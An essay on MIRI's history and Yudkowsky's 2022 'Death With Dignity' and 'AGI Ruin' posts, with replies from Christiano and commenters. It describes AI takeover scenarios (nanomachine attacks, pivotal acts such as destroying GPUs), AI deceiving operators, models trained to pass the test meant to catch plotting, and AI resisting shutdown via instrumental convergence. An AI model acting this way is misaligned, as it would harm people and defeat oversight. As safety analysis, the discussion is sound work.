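# MIRI's 2022 "death with dignity" posts: what they admitted, whom they blamed and how readers took them

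## MIRI's plans and their results before April 2022

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, published two posts arguing that humanity would very probably fail to make advanced AI safe, and that everyone would die as a result. "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" appeared in April, and "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a list of 43 numbered points, on 5 June. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that had worked on the problem for almost two decades. Readers disagreed about whether he was admitting that MIRI's plans had failed.

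Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, though in the June list Yudkowsky asked only for an AI that does not kill everyone. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Much of the argument over these probabilities took place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded. Many of its readers also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The movement's donors paid for much of MIRI's work.

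### From speeding up AI to aligning it

MIRI started out trying to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong once he looked into the alignment problem, which he then called the problem of "Friendly AI". The organization changed its aim around 2003. It consisted of Yudkowsky alone until 2004, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

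From about 2006 to 2012 MIRI mostly tried to interest people in AI risk. It ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, essays on clear thinking that drew many people to LessWrong. MIRI then stopped this work, spun out its rationality training as a separate organization, let Singularity University take over the Summit, and put its effort into mathematics. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) explained that more outreach might add little, and that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing the same job with prestige it could not match. It also reasoned that a clearly stated math problem can interest a mathematician who has no opinion about AI risk. Yudkowsky was blunter that October when he spoke with Open Philanthropy, one of the main effective altruist funders (*10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*). He said that civilization did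 not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect it to start, so the mission was "just go do it".

The mathematical work came to be called agent foundations. It asks how an ideal reasoner should behave when it is smaller than the world it reasons about, and when it must also reason about itself. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein listed the open problems, including decision theory, error tolerance (designing an AI that stays safe despite mistakes in its design) and value specification (stating what the AI should want). Nobody at MIRI expected the theorems to serve as a blueprint for building a safe AI. Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had invented calculus, when the planners would need to develop calculus first.

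In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI graded its own progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), based on the largest result in each research area. Work on logical uncertainty and a related problem earned a 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Its best-known result is logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Error tolerance earned a 1 in both years, although Nate Soares, the executive director, had predicted a 3 each time. Value specification earned a 1 and then a 2. The marks are rough, but MIRI was clearly doing best in the purest theory and worst in the two areas closest to keeping an actual machine under control.

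Soares had never thought the odds were good. In 2014, before he took charge of MIRI, the Financial Times reported his view that there was only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* says the conference brought together about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and other experts. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) says that its author expected to have to defend the idea that smarter-than-human machines are dangerous, but found that attendees quickly agreed there was serious work to do. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants. Soares's estimate of humanity's chances apparently rose into double digits. He later told a colleague that he had lowered it again, partly because the political situation got worse and partly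 because he decided that some of the key people understood the problem less well than he had thought.

### The confidential research push of 2017 to 2020

By 2017 MIRI's senior staff thought AGI might arrive sooner than they had assumed, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players without any large conceptual advance. They still thought it fairly likely that AGI would not arrive by 2035. But they wanted research that could go faster, and they began a new line of research in private.

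Soares explained the idea in MIRI's *2018 update*. Engineers produce most modern AI by gradient descent, a procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well. Nobody designs the resulting mechanism, and it is hard to understand. Soares compared this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures who like ice cream and use birth control. He feared that an AGI trained in a similar way might also end up with goals quite different from the ones its trainers rewarded, and he expected it to be too opaque for anyone to fix. So MIRI looked for a different foundation for powerful AI, one as widely applicable as gradient descent but understandable from the start. Its engineers wrote software to test theoretical ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. MIRI called the purpose of this work "deconfusion",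 which Soares described as becoming able to think about a topic without "continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

The project was ambitious for a small nonprofit. Soares called it blue-sky research that most outsiders would consider of no practical interest, but he thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before anyone built AGI. He also reported that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

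MIRI also decided to keep most new results to itself unless it had a particular reason to release them. An insight into how to build an understandable AI might help other people build a dangerous one, and researchers said they thought more freely when they did not have to weigh that risk in advance. Soares acknowledged that the policy would mean fewer recruits, less outside feedback, and donors who could not easily tell whether the work was worth funding. He also ruled out persuasion as a goal, because he thought enough other people were doing outreach and MIRI should take "a straight shot" at the research.

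Donors funded MIRI anyway. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years and doubled the size of its alignment team. Its spending rose from a budgeted $1.75 million in 2016 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, although the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

That December, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was referring only to the push that began in 2017. Agent foundations research continued, and MIRI pointed to new public work from it, such as Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent without fixing in advance where the agent stops and its environment begins. Some staff were still trying to rescue parts of the failed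 project, while others left.

Soares said he did not know why the plan failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the domain might be too hard, or the underlying theory might have been flawed. A flawed theory would make this a strategic failure, meaning one caused by choosing the wrong plan. A reasonable attempt at a problem that proved too hard would not, or at least not obviously. Because MIRI had kept the work private, outsiders had little evidence for deciding among these explanations. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally called a failed research push "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated that push to 2020 and 2021, so it may not be the same project.

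Slow progress was part of the reason for stopping. Soares argued that alignment researchers have to succeed before AGI arrives, and that they should drop a project that is too slow in favor of one with a real chance. But he had no such project to propose. MIRI was "regrouping", and its leaders were as pessimistic as before about nearly everything other alignment researchers were trying.

### The late 2021 conversations

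MIRI spent 2021 looking for a better plan and found none it was willing to commit to. It kept its older research going on a smaller scale and helped set up a shared office for other groups, including Redwood Research, a new organization running alignment experiments. Its leaders also began to explain themselves in public, mainly by publishing long written conversations with people who disagreed with them. In one, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued over recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could repeatedly redesign itself to become smarter. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, took part in others.

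The bleakest was a chat from early September 2021, which MIRI published on 11 November. Apart from Yudkowsky, nearly all the participants were anonymous. One of them asked Yudkowsky what he would have the field's researchers work on if he could decide for them. He said he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

Instead of a plan, Yudkowsky offered hope for a miracle and preparation for one. He said the preparation probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline is the course of events he thought most likely. He used "miracle" to mean a "positive model violation", which is a fact about AI or the world that contradicts his picture of it and happens to help. Such a fact need not be extremely unlikely, and people who had kept working sensibly would be able to take advantage of it.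 His example of preparation was a team of trustworthy people able to run sizable machine learning experiments without publishing them. No such team seemed to exist, and he thought that any world in which alignment turned out to be feasible would probably need one.

Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting the worst began with competition. He argued that even if a careful company built AGI first, someone else would have it between three months and two years later, through their own research or by stealing the code. It would then spread to less and less careful groups until somebody ran it at full power. To prevent this, the first company would need its AGI to do something drastic, such as design molecular machines powerful enough to stop everyone else. But humans cannot check such designs for hidden dangers, so the company would have to trust the AGI's aims before using it. He did not believe anyone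 could align a system that strong in the time available.

A participant objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could in principle agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was technical at any level of cooperation he found remotely plausible. Another participant asked about stirring up public fear of AI research. Yudkowsky doubted that this would gain more than a short delay, saw no plan for using it, and worried that governments would respond by racing to build AGI themselves. This was a choice about where to put MIRI's effort, and MIRI reversed it in 2023, when it made policy and communication its main work.

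Yudkowsky also criticized the alignment field, describing most of its work as "fake or pointless or predictable", with a few exceptions. He thought Christiano was one of the few people having foundational ideas, but that those ideas were all wrong. When someone answered that big problems get solved by solving many small ones, Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed because the other person expected AGI later and thought alignment was easier. That seems right to me, but it also meant that little in the chat could settle the dispute. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who accepted most of Yudkowsky's specific points, was much more hopeful. He wanted to run only systems whose behavior engineers had mathematically proved would stay within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked what theorem they could prove, since a neural network is an enormous list of numbers and a proof about the arithmetic doesn't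 show what the system is trying to do.

Not all of Yudkowsky's colleagues shared his odds. The five MIRI researchers who answered a 2021 survey on AI risk put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Even the lowest estimate is very high by ordinary standards, but it still gives humanity a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky also worried about the effect of his tone. In a preface to the November transcript, he passed on a warning from the researcher Andrew Critch that gloom about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't try. He added that he thought some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic, two of the top AI companies, would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

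"Dignity" kept coming up in the later conversations, where it became a matter of degree. In a discussion with Soares and the investor Jaan Tallinn, published on 29 November, Yudkowsky imagined developers who test whether their AI is plotting against them. It would be undignified to train the AI on the test meant to catch it, since the AI might then learn only to pass. Carrying on after the AI failed the test would be worse, and never having thought of a test would be worse still. Everyone dies in all of these cases, but some of the developers come closer to surviving than others. The series closed on 2 March 2022 with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a month before the April post.

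## The April 2022 post: what "death with dignity" meant

Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day 2022. It opened with the conclusion that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard", so people who cared about the outcome should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He explained the idea through examples, then defined it mathematically, and finished by answering six sets of questions from an imaginary reader.

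### The verdict on the field

Yudkowsky began with his own organization, writing that "MIRI didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't." He thought Paul Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. He was a little kinder to Chris Olah, who works on interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of neural networks do. At its current pace, Yudkowsky thought, this research might at best let somebody at DeepMind give a highly speculative warning that an AI in training was possibly planning to deceive its operators.

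He then imagined the managers asking what they should do about the warning. Nobody knows, because you can spot a plan to kill you without knowing how to build a system that doesn't have one. So they carry on, telling themselves that the warning might be wrong, that competitors are close behind, and that if the pessimists are right then nothing would help anyway. Soon the warning signal disappears. Yudkowsky didn't explain how, but a few months earlier he had worried about developers training an AI on the test meant to catch it, which would have that effect.

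The story is partly a forecast about interpretability, which readers can check against later results, and partly a claim about how companies behave. Even a much clearer warning would not help if the managers had no safe system to build instead and a rival was a few months behind. Yudkowsky added that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

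His admission about MIRI was fairly narrow. He said it had not solved alignment, but he did not say it should have done something else. Before anyone had tried, a serious effort might have been enough to solve the problem, and he thought it would be much sadder to die without having found out. The only alternative he discussed was to pick easy, irrelevant problems and create an illusion of progress on them, which is a weak comparison. MIRI could also have put more effort into persuasion, for example, but he brushed this aside because he didn't think the problem was mainly social or political.

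### Why he wanted people to aim for dignity

Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would leave it close to zero. It is hard to feel motivated by such a small gain, so he suggested a different target, "especially on an emotional level".

Yudkowsky's examples compare ways for humanity to die. He considered it more dignified to die after somebody had warned the managers of an AI project, even if the managers found reasonable-sounding excuses to continue, than to die with no warning at all. Failing that, researchers might at least have made a serious attempt to detect the danger, but found that the latest system stored its numbers in a slightly different format and that they had no time to adapt. The least dignified outcome was for nobody to try, which he said would be much more likely if Olah had never existed. He gave MIRI similar credit, saying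 that because of its work some people at least understood why training an AI to look friendly does not make it want to be friendly once its abilities reach far beyond its training.

One LessWrong reader described this as a change of goal. Someone who stops working when success looks unlikely can try to change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that success is likely, which may be false. They can also replace the goal of survival, which humanity either achieves or doesn't, with one that allows small amounts of progress.

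Yudkowsky also gave a practical reason, which he called the "real subtext". Efforts that earned dignity would prepare humanity for a "miracle" of the kind he had described in the September 2021 chat. He immediately warned readers not to count on one, using rocket design as a comparison. When a designer misunderstands rockets, the rocket usually explodes earlier than expected rather than landing on target with half its fuel left.

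The imaginary reader first asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and giving up the fight. "Don't be ridiculous," Yudkowsky answered, since giving up would not improve anyone's chances. But he also said that he had burned himself out to some degree and was now trying "a little less hard". Many readers found the phrase "death with dignity" discouraging, whatever he meant by it.

### Dignity as log odds

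Yudkowsky did give dignity a unit. He measured it in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 20% chance means odds of 1/4. Log odds are the logarithm of that number:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of survival. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and every doubling of the odds adds exactly one.

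Suppose a project raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%. The odds almost exactly double, from 1/999 to 1/499, so the project earns about one bit of dignity. Raising the chance from 50% to 67% takes the odds from 1 to about 2, which also earns about one bit, but it adds 17 percentage points to the chance of survival, compared with 0.1 for the first project.

| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Percentage points gained |
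|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

A graph of the chance of survival against log odds is S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost flat at the bottom and top. This is the "logistic success curve" that Yudkowsky mentioned throughout the post, and he placed humanity deep in its "basement". His line about a project that doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" is a joke about rounding, since doubling a tiny chance is worth a full bit even if both numbers round to 0%.

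Bits also add up. Starting from 0.1%, ten projects worth one bit each would bring the chance of survival to about 51%. The first five would only get it to 3%, and the tenth would add about 17 points. Counting in bits gives the early projects as much credit as the late ones, even though someone counting percentage points might see little reason to start. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits would mean humanity didn't die, but he predicted only a handful of projects worth a few bits, then a lot of bad news, and then extinction.

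Some readers wondered why Yudkowsky needed logarithms when the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed a simpler rule, "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky was recommending maxipok together with some beliefs about the situation. In this reader's view, the chance of success starts very low and most plans that seem to offer an attractive 2% are wishful thinking, but many smaller steps could make it easier for a real plan to work if one ever turned up. The reader's example was electing a president who thinks carefully about such risks, which would not solve alignment but would make the president more likely to act on a scientist's warning like Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb.

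### Whether the measure makes sense

One commenter objected that maximizing log odds violates expected-utility theory, the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. Under that theory, someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should judge a gamble by humanity's overall chance of survival if it is taken.

A project that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a project that guarantees 0.5%. But its average log odds are about −8.3 bits, the same as for a flat 0.32% chance, while a sure 0.5% is about −7.6 bits. Someone who maximizes average log odds would therefore take the sure 0.5%. If 100,000 planets faced this choice, about 500 would survive if they all took the sure 0.5%, and about 550 if they all gambled.

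The same arithmetic can make ignorance look valuable. Before anyone knows the gamble's result, humanity's chance is 0.55%, or about −7.5 bits. Once people learn the result, the chance is either 0.1% or 1%, and the average log odds fall to −8.3 bits. So a person trying to maximize dignity would give something up to avoid learning the result. This is odd, because Yudkowsky spent much of the post telling people to face reality.

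A reply to the objection compared dignity to betting. A gambler who expects many more bets should stake a fraction of their money each time rather than risk it all on a 51% chance of doubling it, because a loss would end the game. Similarly, people who expect more opportunities to improve humanity's odds might sensibly collect small gains for now and return to plain probabilities once they are past the low end of the curve. The original commenter was not fully satisfied, arguing that anyone who expects their chances to improve should already have raised their estimate. But the commenter agreed that log odds could be a useful guide for improving a plan step by step. Another reader said that a unit of measurement need not reflect what you value, since people measure wealth in dollars without thinking that every dollar matters equally.

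The objection makes no difference to most decisions. A higher chance of survival always means higher log odds, so both measures rank projects with known effects the same way. The rankings differ only for gambles. While humanity's chance of survival is below 50%, someone who maximizes average dignity will be too cautious about taking them.

Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have treated log odds as his final goal. He said he had fought hardest when humanity's chances looked closer to 50%, and that such times matter more because the success curve is steeper there. If he cared only about dignity, one bit would be worth the same anywhere on the curve, so his remark makes sense only if he was counting the ordinary probability of survival. The commenter was therefore right to object to maximizing dignity for its own sake. But dignity can still serve as a way to keep working when the odds are terrible,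 provided people return to ordinary probabilities when they choose between gambles.

Speyer raised a different worry in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech written for the Secular Solstice. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something unimaginably bad if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a tiny chance of an enormous loss can still outweigh five dollars in a calculation. Speyer argued that if humanity's odds are so low that we need logarithms to track them, then appealing to how wonderful the future could be makes the same kind of mistake, because it lets a huge reward make up for a tiny chance. Dignity partly avoids this, since it lets people care about improving the odds for its own sake, but they still need some reason to think the improvement is worth their time. Speyer also doubted that the odds were so low. A person's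 best model might give very low odds, but they should still leave room for the model to be wrong.

### Planning around a comfortable assumption

Yudkowsky wrote much of the post to warn against two mistakes that he thought frightened people would make. One is to plan as though a comfortable but unlikely assumption were true. His imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and knows of arguments that the scheme is almost certainly doomed. The reader reasons that if those arguments are right, everyone dies anyway, so he might as well act as if they are wrong.

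This has some merit. Suppose you think it 90% likely that humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and 10% likely that you have misjudged the problem and the chance is 50%. A project worth one bit in either case would add about 1.8 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, and roughly 95% of that gain would come from the case in which you were too pessimistic. That makes it tempting to plan only for the hopeful case.

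Yudkowsky's main reply was that something unexpected might make alignment easier, but it is much less likely to be the particular thing your scheme needs. The people who benefit will be those who kept working on the situation as it appeared, and so have the resources and judgment to respond. He objected to treating a hopeful case as 100% likely, which is compatible with giving it its full 10%.

He also argued that people who make one such assumption go on to make more. They meet another unpleasant fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume it away as well. If each assumption independently has a one-in-five chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8% for three assumptions and about 0.03% for five. They are soon planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Yudkowsky said that even if the argument for betting on an unlikely assumption were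 sound, you could use it only once in your life.

He also warned about overconfidence. He expected alignment to be like rocket building or computer security but worse, with many things going wrong that nobody could fully test for in advance. If a scheme seemed certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. If it seemed to have a 40% chance, he would give it 0%. These numbers are much less convincing than the argument about piling up assumptions, which is simple multiplication. He offered no data for them, and a rule that turns 40% into zero already assumes much of the pessimism it is supposed to justify.

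He thought desperate schemes usually do harm, too. They take money and attention from more realistic work, and they tend to come from people who answer every criticism by saying we're all doomed otherwise.

### Desperate and unethical acts

The other mistake is to do something drastic or wrong because the stakes are so high. The imaginary reader suggests lying about how much hope there is, to keep the public calm and get money from supporters. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. If an unexpected chance appeared, they would need people to believe them. He also opposes running through the streets in a panic, because it would lead the public to associate the danger with people who can't control themselves.

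He compared such schemes to robbing a bank and giving the money to the poor. Some people notice by themselves that robbers get caught, that banks pay for insurance, and that a society full of robbers becomes poorer and less trusting. He thought these people could safely reason about consequences because they count all of these effects. He told those who see only the money reaching the poor to give up expected-utility calculations and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

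Yudkowsky then argued that his pessimism was a reason not to break ethical rules. He said people could perhaps debate breaking one if that would really save the world, but it wouldn't, so they would give up their ethics and die anyway. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote, and he concluded that he was a relatively safe person to be around.

One commenter thought this avoided the hard case, and said they would break a rule for even a one-in-100,000 improvement in humanity's odds. Someone replied, drawing on the post, that most people judge such tiny gains badly and often mistake something harmful for something helpful. That is a reasonable answer to most actual schemes, but it doesn't rule out one that would work. Neither did Yudkowsky, who said he would do nothing extreme and unethical "unless it would really actually save the world" and asked readers not to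 take his words as a promise to play nice. A more hopeful person could accept everything he said about failure and still think their own scheme would succeed. His point about lying holds up better, because trust matters at any probability of survival.

The imaginary reader finally asked whether it was wise to say all this in public, since it might drive fools to desperation. Yudkowsky replied that he had tried for some time to avoid causing panic, that this hadn't particularly worked, and that there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He also thought that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked openly about the danger.

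### What was a joke

Question six asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky had introduced the question as an easy way out for people who could not cope with the rest, and he cheerfully encouraged them to take it. He answered "Why, of course!" and then suggested the post was a preview of what he might need to say later if things became that desperate. When the reader asked which of the two to believe, he said to work out what is true and consider nothing else.

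Unsurprisingly, this confused people. Speyer, who quoted the post at length, could not tell how seriously to take it or how far Yudkowsky endorsed the idea. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, read it as combining a claim that humanity is very likely doomed, a goal of maximizing the log odds of survival, and a mindset for pursuing that goal. He was not convinced by the mindset, even supposing the claim and the goal were right.

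Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, settled the question in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed before he posted it. As far as he knew, only the title and the answer to question six were jokes. He explained that the title was a joke because neither believing that humanity will probably die nor a way of thinking about it is a strategy. The answer to question six was a joke because Yudkowsky was pretending that the rest of the post was one. Everything else was already Yudkowsky's honest opinion, not a preview of something he might say later. He wrote it in his usual colloquial style, so "0%" did not literally mean zero.

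Bensinger also addressed what readers might infer about MIRI from the title. He said that a plurality of its research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low, and that MIRI would continue to make decisions accordingly. But MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it was open to becoming more optimistic if the situation improved. It did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's estimate or to think in terms of dignity.

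A reader told Bensinger that some people felt "hung out to dry" because Yudkowsky had dismissed most alignment research without saying what the researchers should do instead. Bensinger suggested looking for new approaches to alignment and for ways to understand what happens inside neural networks. He also wanted teams ready to run large experiments if a promising idea appeared, and he agreed that MIRI was overdue for a post explaining its strategy.

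Bensinger cited his own 2021 survey, in which the five MIRI answers ranged from 66% to 98%, as evidence that the staff disagreed among themselves (Bensinger, 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). Respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. A future in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential would count, and one respondent complained that even a great future might qualify if it could have been far better. The figures may therefore overstate how likely these researchers thought extinction from misaligned AI was. But they leave out disasters caused by an AI that does exactly what its owners want.

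Another question was about the same loss of value, but caused by humanity not doing enough technical safety research. The MIRI answers ranged more widely, from 26% to 98%. The researcher who answered 26% gave 66% on the question about AI systems, explaining that even if somebody solved alignment, the builders might apply the solution badly or not at all. Alignment might also cost too much in a competitive race, or be impossible.

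Bensinger sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Their median answer to the question about AI systems was 30%, less than half the lowest MIRI figure. Seventeen of the recipients worked at MIRI, so the five respondents who gave MIRI as their affiliation may not be typical, as Bensinger pointed out in his comment.

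## The June 2022 list: why Yudkowsky expected alignment to fail

In April 2022 Yudkowsky told readers how poor he thought humanity's chances were, but he gave few of his technical reasons. He supplied them that June in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he introduced as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". The last seven of its 43 points criticize the alignment field. The first 36 overlap a good deal but form a single argument.

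Yudkowsky took two ideas for granted. Orthogonality is the idea that an AI can be extremely capable whatever its goal is. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. So an AI might kill people even if its goal has nothing to do with them, because they use resources it needs and might interfere with it.

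### How low he set the target

Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AGI that did some enormously useful piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This is a far lower standard than perfect human values or a mathematical proof of safety, which people often assume alignment requires. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he wrote. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in making extinction less than certain, and that a team able to do that could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more work.

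Yudkowsky expected nobody to live, which makes his pessimism more extreme than it may first appear. Someone can doubt that engineers will ever give an AI exactly the right values and still expect most people to live.

He also thought the problem was solvable. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that work, he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared those methods to the ReLU, a function used in neural networks. Training a network involves passing a correction backwards through its layers. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, a function whose slope is never steeper than 1/4, so over ten layers these slopes alone shrink the correction at least a million times. The ReLU, which replaced it, outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for positive numbers, so it passes the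 correction back through them without shrinking it. The ReLU is also simpler than the sigmoid, yet the field took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expected the first builders of AGI to have only alignment's equivalent of sigmoids.

Yudkowsky thought ordinary science could find better alignment methods if it had a century and unlimited retries, but he predicted that people would not find them in time for the first attempt that mattered.

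### The argument in six premises

In order, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI capable of killing everyone will do so if its goals are wrong, so its makers cannot learn from that mistake and try again.
2. They have little time to prepare, because other developers will soon be able to build an equally dangerous AI.
3. The only way to remove this deadline is a pivotal act, an action strong enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and no AI weak enough to be harmless can perform one.
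4. Nobody can train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so whatever makes it safe has to carry over from harmless training conditions to dangerous ones.
5. Training shapes an AI's behavior without reliably giving it the goals its trainers want, so its good behavior is likely to break down in the new conditions.
6. People cannot make up for this by inspecting the AI, because they cannot read its thoughts well enough or foresee what its plans will do.

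Yudkowsky concluded that the first AGI powerful enough to matter would almost certainly kill everyone if people built it with anything like the methods they had in 2022.

Paul Christiano answered the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in a sudden coup. He also agreed that no existing plan was very likely to work without many changes along the way. But he objected to several of Yudkowsky's premises, and even more to Yudkowsky's confidence in them.

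### One critical try and a deadline

Yudkowsky argued that AI would not stall at the human level, citing AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after a day or so of playing against itself. He then described the least he thought a much smarter AI could do. In his scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and pays or persuades somebody to mix the results. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and strike at the same moment.

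The critical try begins before any such attack, when people first run an AI that could design these machines and either has permission to build them or could get onto the internet without permission. Running an AI would also count if it could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or could manipulate whoever exchanged messages with it.

Yudkowsky thought people could not avoid this moment by deciding not to build AGI. GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it. If the biggest developers all held back, they would only postpone the problem, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He thought humanity faced a deadline and had only one try, and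 that either constraint would be a terrible threat even without the other.

Christiano accepted that humanity gets only one critical try. But he said Yudkowsky often slid from this to a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from failures beforehand. Researchers can, for example, build small models that fail in the ways they fear, and measure their interpretability tools against standards the tools do not yet meet. Christiano thought the trouble was that nothing forces companies to do this work, since they can build valuable products without solving alignment. He thought this made it vastly harder to get institutions to act well, but not much harder to do the science.

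Yudkowsky had written that people could gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but he worried that it wouldn't be enough. He repeated this worry in a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, which Kosoy wrote for LessWrong's review of posts from 2022. He said that guessing the right method would be "still impossibly hard" even with some safe attempts on weak systems.

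One reader of Christiano's reply proposed a middle position, in which careful experiments might prevent all the embarrassing failures, but failures nobody had imagined might still turn up occasionally once AI was dangerous. The risk would then depend on how common such surprises are and how long people have to run dangerous systems before they find a reliable solution. Christiano was right that having one critical try does not make earlier experiments useless, but whether their lessons still apply to a much stronger AI depends on how training works.

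### Why a weak AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky argued that developers could not escape the difficulty of aligning dangerous AI by building only weak AI. He compared weak AI to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later. As he had argued in the September 2021 chat, whoever built powerful AI first would need to use it to stop everyone else.

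His usual example of a pivotal act was burning all the world's GPUs, probably with a swarm of tiny machines. He didn't advocate this, and thought it somewhat harder than necessary. He used it because every pivotal act he knew of was politically unacceptable to mention, and this one showed roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He recommended asking whether an alignment proposal could work on a system able to shut down all the GPUs. He thought the proposed system would usually be either too weak to do this or too powerful for the proposal to make it safe.

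Yudkowsky argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not perform a pivotal act. If it could do only what people can work out for themselves, they should already be able to perform the act, and they can't. If it could do more, its abilities would also serve harmful ends, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He compared a useful AGI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its design actively prevents a meltdown.

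The dilemma leaves out an AI that is no smarter than a good researcher but much faster and cheaper. Developers could run thousands of copies, which together might do work that would take people much longer. Much of Christiano's optimism depended on something like this.

Christiano thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. Aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually, without any single decisive action, by doing alignment research and by showing people convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is. They could also use up what he called the "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He also thought the search for a pivotal act was politically harmful, because a company able to destroy everyone else's GPUs could equally dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He did not expect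 ordinary policy to succeed in restricting powerful computers, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

A commenter gave several reasons why aligned AIs might leave plenty of free energy for a hostile one. Their owners might not trust them to guard nuclear weapons or improve themselves, while a rogue AI would not wait for permission. A defense might also be illegal or destructive. For example, people might never agree to release self-replicating machines across national borders, even if that were the only protection against other self-replicating machines. And an attacker can choose whichever attack is hardest to stop, including one no human would want, such as removing the oxygen from the air.

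This answer shows that having many helpful AIs does not guarantee protection from a hostile one, but it does not show that protection has to come from a single act. Kosoy, who was closer to Yudkowsky on most questions, also disliked the term and preferred "AI defense system". That wording makes the premise easier to argue for, because it leaves open what form the defense would take while keeping the claim that it would need a powerful aligned AI.

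### Whether AI would help with alignment first

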